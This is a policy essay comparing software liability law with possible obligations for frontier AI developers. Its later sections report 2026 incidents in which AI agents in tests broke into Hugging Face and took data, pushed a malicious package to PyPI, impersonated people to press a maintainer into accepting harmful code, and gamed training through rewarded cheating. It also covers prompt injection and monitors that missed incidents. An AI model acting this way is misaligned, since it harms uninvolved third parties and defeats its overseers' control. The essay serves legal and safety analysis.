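# Software Liability Reform as a Template for Frontier AI Developer Obligations

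## How software makers came to be held responsible for insecure products

Software liability law determines who pays when a flaw in a program causes harm. For most of the industry's history, the user paid. If a criminal exploited a flaw in a firm's accounting software and the firm lost a week's trade, the firm bore the loss, no matter how little the software's maker had done to look for the flaw. In the past few years, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have each tried to shift part of that cost to the makers. Their measures include liability rules, legal shields for companies that follow approved practices, exemptions for open-source software (software whose code anyone may use and change), duties to report flaws, and fines.

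The same governments now have to decide what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should owe when a model does harm that neither the company nor the user intended. Software law is the nearest template, since a model is a kind of software and reaches its users under similar licence terms, but it is very new. The main European liability rules begin to apply on 9 December 2026, the American effort produced no statute, and British officials are still collecting comments.

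### Why the losses stayed with users

Licence terms gave makers their strongest protection. Anyone who installs a program accepts its maker's terms, in which the maker typically promises nothing about security and refuses to pay if something goes wrong. Dempsey (2023), in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail*, observed that makers impose such disclaimers on both consumers and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) attributed these terms to market power, saying that a dominant maker can insist on a full disclaimer and then has less reason to test its product before release.

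A software licence binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) shuts down a factory, and a parts supplier loses orders from that factory, its biggest customer. The supplier has no contract with the maker of the factory's software, so no disclaimer blocks its claim. It would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs that applies between strangers, where the economic loss rule would be an obstacle.

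Under that rule, nobody can recover in tort for a purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to other property. American courts apply it with exceptions that vary by state, and English courts apply a similar rule. Suppose a faulty control program drops a lift and breaks a passenger's leg. The passenger can claim for the injury and for the wages lost while it heals. If the program merely stops the lift for a week, and a café on the top floor loses its customers, the café can claim nothing in tort. Judges defend the rule on the grounds that businesses can divide such losses between themselves by contract, and that financial losses spread from an accident with no natural stopping point. Both grounds have some force, but most of the damage from insecure software is purely financial, like the café's. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British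 economy an estimated £1.9 billion, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, and sums like that consist largely of stopped production and lost orders.

It was also unclear whether software is a "product" at all. Product liability law spares an injured person from having to prove that anyone was careless, but legislators in the 1980s wrote it with physical goods in mind. A downloaded program is less clearly a product than a toaster is, and a program that runs on its maker's own servers and reaches the customer through a browser looks more like a service. European lawmakers acknowledged in the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) that the meaning of "product" had caused legal uncertainty. According to Martin, the legal status of software and AI systems in Britain is still unclear for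 the same reason.

Finally, a vulnerability, or weakness in software, harms nobody until an attacker exploits it, so the direct cause of harm in most security cases is a criminal. Courts have long hesitated to make one person pay for another's deliberate crime, and a software maker could compare itself to a locksmith, whom nobody sues after a burglary. The comparison is weaker when the maker knew of the flaw and shipped the product anyway, but a claimant still had to win that argument, usually against a defendant that held all the technical evidence.

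### The legal ideas behind the reforms

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon is negligent towards a customer who slips on it, but one who mops it up within minutes and puts out a sign probably is not, even if a customer slips in the meantime. The level of precaution the law expects is called the standard of care, and most of the difficulty in a negligence case is in deciding what that level is.

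Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. In many American states, for example, a dog's owner owes compensation for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before and the owner had it on a lead.

Product liability law makes manufacturers responsible for injuries caused by defective products, and in Europe this liability is strict. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and scalds its owner, the owner need not show what went wrong at the factory, but must show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. A product is defective, roughly, if it lacks the safety people may rightly expect. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it cuts a finger, so its maker owes nothing. Strict product liability is therefore narrower than it sounds, and for software it will depend almost entirely on what courts accept as a defect.

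All of these rest on a policy question about who should bear a loss if the aim is to have fewer losses. One answer, which the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi did most to develop, is the least-cost avoider, meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If a stair rail in an office building works loose, the owner can fix it with one screw, while hundreds of visitors would each have to notice it and take care. Making the owner pay for falls gives the owner a reason to fix the rail.

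Dempsey, a lecturer in law at Berkeley, compared software liability to a 1916 case about a faulty wheel on a Buick. Buick argued, much as software makers do now, that it had no contract with the driver because it sold to dealers, and that it had merely assembled the car, using a wheel bought from another firm. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected both arguments. He held that Buick could not sell a finished car without ordinary tests of its parts, and that the duty to inspect grew with the probable danger. Only Buick, and not the driver or the dealer, could see how the car was made. The 2023 strategy followed the same reasoning, without using Calabresi's term, when it proposed to place responsibility on "the stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes".

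The argument is strongest when only the maker could have prevented the problem, for instance by not shipping a product with a known security hole or an insecure default setting. It weakens once a fix is available. A customer who ignores a free security update for a year could arguably have prevented the resulting breach more easily than the maker, who can do little except force the update. By the same reasoning, the White House would have exempted an open-source developer whose component ends up in someone else's commercial product, because the company that chose the component, and earns money from it, is better placed to check it.

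### The American attempt

The idea of software liability was decades old by the time a government took it up, as Messieh (2024) noted in *Design questions in the software liability debate*. Software makers had objected strongly, legislators had worried about innovation, and scholars had found the conceptual questions hard. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to study cyber defence, had made a similar recommendation before the Biden administration adopted the idea as policy in March 2023. The administration started from the premise that market forces had failed to spread good security practice and often rewarded companies for rushing out vulnerable products.

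The proposed law would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. It would also set a standard of care, with higher standards for software in specific high-risk settings, and create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it follows approved practices. The White House pointed to the Secure Software Development Framework for those practices. The framework is a catalogue of methods from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

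The elements depend on one another. Without the limit on disclaimers, makers would contract out of any standard that Congress set. If the limit were the only element, each judge or jury would decide afresh what a reasonable software company does, and makers could not know beforehand whether they had done enough. The safe harbour reduces that uncertainty by listing practices that suffice, but it is only as good as the list. The White House accepted that even the most advanced security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability, so the scheme did not require flawless code and was essentially based on negligence.

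Only Congress could enact it, and Congress did not. The first official follow-up, as the Cyber Policy Portal records, was a plan for the Office of the National Cyber Director to hold a legal symposium on possible approaches. This was a modest but sensible step, because there was no agreement on what the standard of care should be. According to Martin, that disagreement stalled the effort for years. The Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, had called the prospects for legislation "uncertain at best" and thought the administration might use its existing powers instead.

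One of those powers was the government's own purchasing. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to software that federal agencies used, President Biden signed an executive order on the security of software suppliers. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces what followed. NIST wrote its framework, and the White House budget office then issued memoranda in 2022 and 2023 directing agencies to collect a signed statement from each software vendor that it had developed its product in line with NIST's guidance. Vendors that wanted federal business had to sign, and the cybersecurity agency CISA was to keep the statements in a central repository.

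The Trump administration dismantled this in two steps. In June 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) struck several provisions from an order Biden had issued late in his term, including a plan to write the collection of vendor statements into the federal purchasing regulations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Trump's order kept NIST working on its framework. In January 2026, the budget director, Vought, cancelled the two memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called their requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency may still ask a vendor for the statement.

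Industry opinion on the burden was milder than Vought's. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote on behalf of SAFECode, a trade group for secure software development, that it had not found the requirement especially burdensome and that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly pass. SAFECode's main complaint was that the statement covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Companies with mature programmes are the least likely to feel the burden, however, and the requirement's effect, if any, would be on the others. Vought's charge that the requirement was "unproven" is harder to answer. His memorandum contains no figures on whether the statements reduced breaches, but a scheme that lasted a little over three years and relied on vendors' descriptions of themselves was never likely to produce good ones.

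### Two European laws

The European Union went further, adopting two laws on 23 October 2024. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) obliges manufacturers to meet security requirements and allows authorities to fine those that do not. The new Product Liability Directive gives an injured person the right to sue for compensation.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements". The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. The Act regulates how companies design, develop and produce these products, and as an EU regulation it applies in every member state without further legislation. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with an early warning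 to the authorities. Most of the other requirements, including the duties on design and development, apply from 11 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Regulators therefore have less than three months' experience with the reporting rules and none with the main requirements.

The Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985, and it is easiest to judge by the four obstacles that had protected software makers. The articles of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), to give the same law its official number, remove three of them:

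- Software is a product. The preamble adds that this holds whether a customer stores it on a device or reaches it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.
- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.
- If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. An attacker's involvement is thus no longer a defence in itself.

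The directive leaves the fourth obstacle in place. It compensates natural persons, but not companies, for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used solely for work and data used even partly for work. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability on its own. If a defective update wipes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but a manufacturer in Jaguar Land Rover's position has no claim under the directive and would have to look to its contracts or to national tort law. The same gap is already visible with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an agent, and the directive would make a company that sells an agent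 under its own brand pay for injuries to people but not for lost money.

The EU also departed from the American plan by choosing strict liability. EU lawmakers reasoned that liability without fault is the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technological production fairly. An injured consumer cannot reconstruct how a company wrote its code, and should not lose for that reason. The usual objection is that all software contains flaws, so a maker might pay for errors that no reasonable amount of testing would have found. The directive partly addresses this with a defence for defects that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed. No court has yet ruled on how broad that defence is for software.

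The directive requires member states to change their own laws, and it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In Germany, the Bundestag passed the implementing law in October, the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability since 1989. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects its practical effect to become clear only with the first court rulings, since judges will have to decide when a software fault justifies damages. Those rulings are some way off, because someone must first be harmed by a product that is not yet on sale, and then sue without settling.

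### Britain asks for comments

The British debate has split into two consultations. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, is looking at product liability in general. Its review began with *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), and it opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026 that closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* follows the European model closely. It proposes widening "product" to include software and AI systems, however they are delivered, adding compensation for lost data, and letting courts presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. A final report should come in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on it. Northern Ireland is to adopt the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm CMS in *Product Liability reform*, so for a time a defective app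 may give rise to different rights there than in England.

The government has so far only promised the other consultation. In its budget of 28 October 2026, it said it would consult in 2027 on insecure technology and "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin, who found the pledge in one bullet point of a 166-page document, called it the first of its kind from a British government. The pledge leaves open which department will be in charge and whether ministers are considering a right to sue, statutory duties on vendors, or both. This consultation could still matter more than the Law Commission's work, because only this one might cover businesses' losses.

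Pressure to hold software makers responsible for insecure products had built up over some years. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in 2025 that companies already knew how to build secure products but lacked the commercial incentive to do so. In November 2025 a House of Commons committee urged ministers to make the government's voluntary code of practice for software security binding, with penalties. The cybersecurity bill now before the House of Lords does not go that far and concentrates on operators of critical infrastructure and their suppliers. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has lobbied against vendor liability, arguing that it would stifle innovation.

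Britain has had strict liability for defective products for almost 40 years. Yet according to the Law Commission, there is little reported case law under the statute, and what there is suggests that claimants struggle to prove defect and causation, particularly in complex technical cases. If software follows the same pattern as physical goods, a right to sue software makers could be in force for a long time before anyone learns much from it. For now, the case that liability makes software safer rests on economic reasoning and on analogies with industries such as carmaking.

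### What frontier developers already owe

Most duties specific to frontier developers concern disclosure and risk management. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires large ones to publish them and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state relies on the companies' expertise while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information about three weeks later, Risto Uuk of the Future of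 Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives people harmed by a model a new right to damages, so they still depend on contract, negligence and product liability.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants obtain evidence from AI companies and prove that a company's fault had caused their loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive it, and the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared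 AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had taken the same view at a summit in Dublin the week before.

Van Sparrentak's charger is the easy case, because from 9 December the Product Liability Directive will cover a consumer injured by a defective AI system much as it covers one burned by a charger. The harder case is the incident that revived the debate, in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided. Kokalari's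 rulebook would let the Commission fine a developer after such an incident, but the victim would receive none of the money. Hugging Face could not rely on the Product Liability Directive either, because it is a company. It could sue for negligence, but it would face the economic loss rule for any purely financial losses, as the customers of software makers have.

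## How model misbehaviour differs from a software vulnerability

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face through flaws in the company's own software. OpenAI had never asked them to do this. Legislators drafted the new software laws with flaws like Hugging Face's in mind. Whether those laws also suit conduct like the agents' depends on how closely such conduct resembles a software flaw.

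### What the terms cover

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can exploit, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines it in much the same way. Not every bug is a vulnerability. If a calculator app rounds its answers wrongly, an attacker cannot use that bug to get into a phone. But a login page that accepts any password longer than a thousand characters has a vulnerability, even if no attacker ever discovers the flaw.

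Model misbehaviour is harmful conduct by a model that neither its developer nor its user intended. Researchers usually discuss it as a failure of alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. The definition of misbehaviour depends on what people intended and leaves out what the model believed or wanted, because nobody, including a court, can yet establish that reliably. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that some of them had attacked real companies during tests, apparently because they mistook the real internet for a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic backed away from that explanation and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

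Misuse is harm that a user deliberately causes with a model, so it always involves a person who meant to do wrong. Misbehaviour may involve no such person, which makes a large legal difference. Discussing OpenAI in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out that the crime of hacking requires that someone "knowingly" hack. If a model breaks into a company and no human knew that it would, there may be no criminal to prosecute, leaving the victim with only civil law.

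AI companies also suffer ordinary security breaches, in which no model misbehaves. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) describes a breach of Spaces, a part of Hugging Face where people share AI apps. Intruders got in and may have copied members' login secrets. Members would have faced the same risk if the site had hosted photographs instead of AI apps.

Prompt injection falls under both definitions. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, such as "forward the last ten emails to this address", and an agent that reads the page carries it out. The weakness lies in how the model responds to text, so programmers cannot trace it to a faulty line of code. Developers therefore measure how often attacks succeed. In its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best score so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks, but a benchmark score does not show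 that the weakness has been fixed.

### Four test cases

Four cases cover most of the ways in which an AI product can hurt someone:

- Case A: an attacker exploits a coding flaw in an AI product. A chatbot's website fails to check who is requesting a file, and a thief downloads other customers' conversations.
- Case B: a user talks a model into helping with a crime. A fraudster claims to be writing a novel, and the model drafts the emails that the fraudster then sends to pensioners.
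- Case C: a deployed agent harms a third party though nobody asked it to. A shop tells an agent to make its website load faster. The agent finds that a florist's site on the same server is using most of the memory, and shuts it down in the week before Valentine's Day.
- Case D: a model harms a third party during internal testing, before any release.

Case A is a plain software vulnerability. Case B is misuse, though it resembles a vulnerability because the user gets around a refusal that the developer tried to build in. Cases C and D are misbehaviour. Case C involves a deployer, meaning a person or company that uses someone else's model in a product or task. The deployer here is the shop, which chose the agent, gave it access to the server and could perhaps have limited what it touched. Case D has no deployer, and the developer, sometimes with an outside tester, controls everything.

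Serious examples of case C are still hard to find. AISI wrote in August 2026 that it had no clear indication that conduct like that in its own test was occurring outside testing. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Case D, however, happened several times in 2026.

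### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. Some agents that could not solve the exercises reached the internet, looked for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face to get them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model kept for internal use was mainly responsible, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

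The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some of the private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. The disclosure reported no tampering with the public models and datasets that users download, but Hugging Face was still checking whether partners or customers had lost data. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public statement that the models had also used accounts on four other services, one of them to store data. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing.

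Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its tests to the break-in, and it said so publicly the next day. It deactivated the research model, paused some training, and gave two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate independently. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May and that some early signals should have led to a faster response, which would support a negligence claim against it.

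Neither company put a figure on the damage. Most of what they describe is staff time, repairs and the loss of secrecy.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's test, in the same month, did less damage but involved more deception. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which was then its standard practice. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

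In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The model also sent messages to other real people, and some of the messages contained harmful code. AISI found no real-world harm, although the maintainer and the recipients had to deal with an attack that nobody had ordered. The institute warned that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on alert humans.

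AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to clear up what the agents had left behind. It also contacted the people affected and arranged to work with METR on an outside review. AISI now gives a model internet access during a test only when there is a reason to, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

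The test is an imperfect example of case D because a public body ran it rather than the developer. AISI accepted that it had been slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. If the malicious code had gone in, its victims would have had to decide whether to blame the company that made the model or the institute that gave it internet access.

Anthropic's own incidents are better examples, and two of them did real damage. Both happened during tests built by an outside partner, which had left internet access open by mistake. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded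 user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the response, which included closer monitoring and conditions that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

### Six properties compared

| Property | Software vulnerability | Model misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm require an attacker? | Yes | No |
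| Can engineers locate the fault? | Usually, in particular lines of code | Only roughly, in training or circumstances |
| Can they reproduce it? | Usually on demand | As a rate over many runs |
| Does a patch remove it? | Usually | Retraining and outside controls make it rarer |
| Who suffers? | Mainly the product's users | Often strangers to the product |
| Can harm precede release? | Rarely | Yes |

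The victim is better off when there is no attacker, because the developer cannot blame a criminal. A software maker sued over a breach can do that, but OpenAI could not over the Hugging Face incident, because its models took what it called "dangerous actions that no human directed". In case D only the developer can be blamed, and in case C only the developer and the deployer. Case B is closer to an ordinary software breach, because the fraudster is both an attacker and a customer.

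The fault behind a model's misbehaviour is much harder to locate than a software vulnerability. Hugging Face traced the intrusion to two weak points in the code that processes datasets, and closed them within days. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there is no equivalent place to look. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of what it called biased reasoning, Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets were real. It found no single root cause. OpenAI got somewhat further. It saw complex cheating become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and found that training had rewarded it. It also found that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed among themselves came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These findings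 are useful evidence about causes, but they do not identify a component that a claimant could argue in court was defective.

Model misbehaviour can be reproduced, but not on every run. In an exercise Anthropic built with no solution within the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. A single run can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, one of Anthropic's research models broke off a real attack when it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same episode, it mostly continued the attack.

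*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI test and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

However, all these replications were simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying its 30% figure to the real world, and insurers should be too. Software engineers rarely have this problem, because a program behaves the same way in a test as in use unless someone has written it to cheat, as Volkswagen's engineers did with its diesel cars.

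A patch resolves most software vulnerabilities and shifts some of the responsibility to customers who fail to install it. Model misbehaviour has no equivalent fix. The drop from 80% to 30% is a large improvement, but it does not amount to a patch. Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, shows the same pattern. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that nearly all the severe incidents involving the model came from internal versions before the final one. Anthropic called the final model greatly improved but said that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent".

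Developers can also put controls around a model without changing it, which may do more good than retraining. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Anthropic concluded that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents. But one type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, like the model, would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

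The victims of a vulnerability are mostly the product's users, and most of them have accepted its licence terms. The victims of the 2026 incidents generally hadn't accepted any terms from the developer. They included a customer of the cloud company Modal, the maintainer of an open-source project, and Hugging Face, none of whom had chosen to take part in a test. Because such victims haven't agreed to a disclaimer, they face one fewer obstacle than software customers do in holding the developer liable. The difference is one of degree, since ransomware also hurts a factory's suppliers and an agent can delete its own user's files.

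The template fits worst on timing. Unfinished software normally stays on its maker's computers and affects no one else, so legislators have been able to attach most duties to the moment when a product reaches the market. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was an exception, but Uber had put that car on a public road. OpenAI's research model reached other companies' servers from a test that was meant to have no internet access. The company had no plans to sell the model, so a law whose duties begin at sale would never have applied to it.

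### The case for the analogy

Defenders of the software template can reply that this comparison makes software seem more predictable than it is. A large program has millions of lines, written by people who have since left, and nobody can predict everything it will do. Some faults appear only when two operations coincide, and engineers may spend months failing to reproduce them. Patches can introduce new flaws. The White House's proposal therefore asked only for reasonable care. If the law can punish careless development without requiring perfect software, it can in principle do the same for models.

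The 2026 incidents support this argument because much of what went wrong was a failure of ordinary security. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it was not running them on those tests. Courts and regulators can ask whether a developer isolated a test properly, or whether anyone was monitoring it, without a theory of why models misbehave. They already ask such questions about laboratories and chemical plants.

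Foreseeability is also less of an obstacle than it might seem, given how strange the events were. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. But it had reported milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. A software maker is in a similar position when it knows from experience that another memory error will turn up but can't say which one.

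Hosted models are in one respect easier to correct than most software, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, without relying on customers to install an update. When Anthropic found weaknesses in how a model handled some child-safety matters, it largely addressed them by rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, and left changes in training to later models. OpenAI could withdraw its research model altogether. This control strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible under the least-cost-avoider reasoning. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, and the developer cannot change those copies.

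The analogy is therefore stronger than the table alone suggests, and in case D it is strongest for the developer's precautions. A company can keep an unreleased model away from the internet, though this hinders its research somewhat. Case C is harder because people buy agents to act on the outside world. The shop's agent needs access to the server to speed up the website, so isolating it to protect the florist would stop it from doing its job. The florist has to rely instead on the model's training, the limits the shop sets and the controls the developer builds around the product, each of which can lower the chance of harm but not eliminate it.

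## What counts as a defect or a failure of care

If no control on the shop's agent can rule out harm to the florist, a court has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Lawyers already face this problem with ordinary software. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey considered warranty, negligence, product liability and certification as foundations for a new law, and concluded that they all lead to the question "How buggy is too buggy?"

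### A floor of avoidable flaws

Dempsey would begin with a floor, a set of flaws so familiar and easy to avoid that a company should be liable for shipping any of them. He would draw it from the list of common software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract. One entry is the hard-coded password. A programmer writes the same login into every router of a given model, and anyone who learns it can get into all of them. Another is SQL injection, where a website passes text from its search box straight to its database, so a visitor can type a command and download the customer records. Programmers have known how to prevent both for more than twenty years.

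He looks at the product first because he finds the existing frameworks for secure development too indefinite to decide a lawsuit. They describe a process, and a company can go through the whole process and still ship a hard-coded password. (He would use process for a different purpose, as the basis of a safe harbour for flaws above the floor.)

The floor suits software because engineers can find the flaw in the code, experts agree that it is a flaw, and developers can avoid it with little effort. Case A, the chatbot website that let a thief download other customers' conversations, meets all three conditions. Missing authorisation checks are on MITRE's list, so the floor would cover the case without any change.

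Misbehaviour fails the first condition and mostly fails the others. Even OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded its research model for cheating is hard to turn into a rule, because developers already try not to reward cheating and discover afterwards that they have.

There is no official list of avoidable causes of AI misbehaviour comparable to MITRE's. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, noted that bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun to compile the worst practices in cybersecurity, and called for a similar effort on AI development. OWASP, a non-profit that has long published lists of website risks, has produced the closest equivalent so far, a list of ten risks in applications built on language models. One entry, "excessive agency", means giving an AI application more functions, permissions or independence than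 its task needs. That describes the shop's agent fairly well, because it had the power to stop other people's programs. But the list is mainly for companies that build products on models, and it helps little in judging how a developer trained a model.

The incidents of 2026 would support a different short floor. It might require that hacking exercises be cut off from the internet unless they need it, and that available monitors stay switched on. AISI's test and the tests run by Anthropic's partner would have broken the first rule, and OpenAI would have broken the second. These rules concern what a developer does rather than what its product contains, the reverse of what Dempsey prefers. But he objected to process rules because they are vague, and these are specific. Logs show whether a monitor was running as clearly as code shows a hard-coded password. The two rules would cover much of case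 D, where a model does harm during internal testing, but almost nothing in case B, where a fraudster gets the model to write his emails.

### Naming a safer design

In most American courts, a claimant who alleges that a product's design is defective has to show that another design would have reduced the risk at reasonable cost, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Suppose a lawnmower's blade keeps spinning after the user lets go of the handle. The claimant's expert can produce a mower whose blade stops within seconds, and show that the part that stops it costs a few dollars and that the mower cuts grass just as well. Software claimants can often do the same. If a router comes with the same password for every customer, for example, the claimant can point to a rival's router that comes with a different one for each.

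The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would apply this test to AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill's drafters adapted traditional product liability law partly by replacing "manufacturing" with "development". Claimants would still have to find the alternative design.

An alternative design counts only if it was available when the company released the product, so a claimant could not use the better-behaved Mythos 5.1 to show that Mythos 5 was defective. A rival's model from the same month would meet that condition, but the developer would reply that the rival's model is less capable and so not a fair comparison. The claimant would have to find two models that are about equally useful but differ in how often they attack strangers, and then persuade a court that simulations had measured the difference properly.

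Claimants would do better to propose changes to the instructions and software around the model than to the model itself. In some tests, OpenAI's models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That setup is a safer alternative design in the ordinary legal sense, since OpenAI had built it, tested it and put it on sale. In case C, the florist could propose an agent that asks permission before it stops a program it did not start, which would slow the shop down a little. In case B, the alternative is a stricter filter on requests for persuasive emails. It would also block some real novelists' requests, and reasonable people would disagree about whether that is an improvement.

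The most detailed defect test for models comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states. It would make a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. A court must consider whether a person had a genuine ability to understand the model's actions and stop them in time, whether the developer put reasonable safety and security measures in place, whether it tested the model with enough rigour and independence, and whether it warned of the risks it knew about. A control that nobody could use under realistic conditions would not protect the developer from liability. For example, if the shop's agent asks for approval two hundred times an hour and the shopkeeper clicks yes to everything, a court could still find the agent defective.

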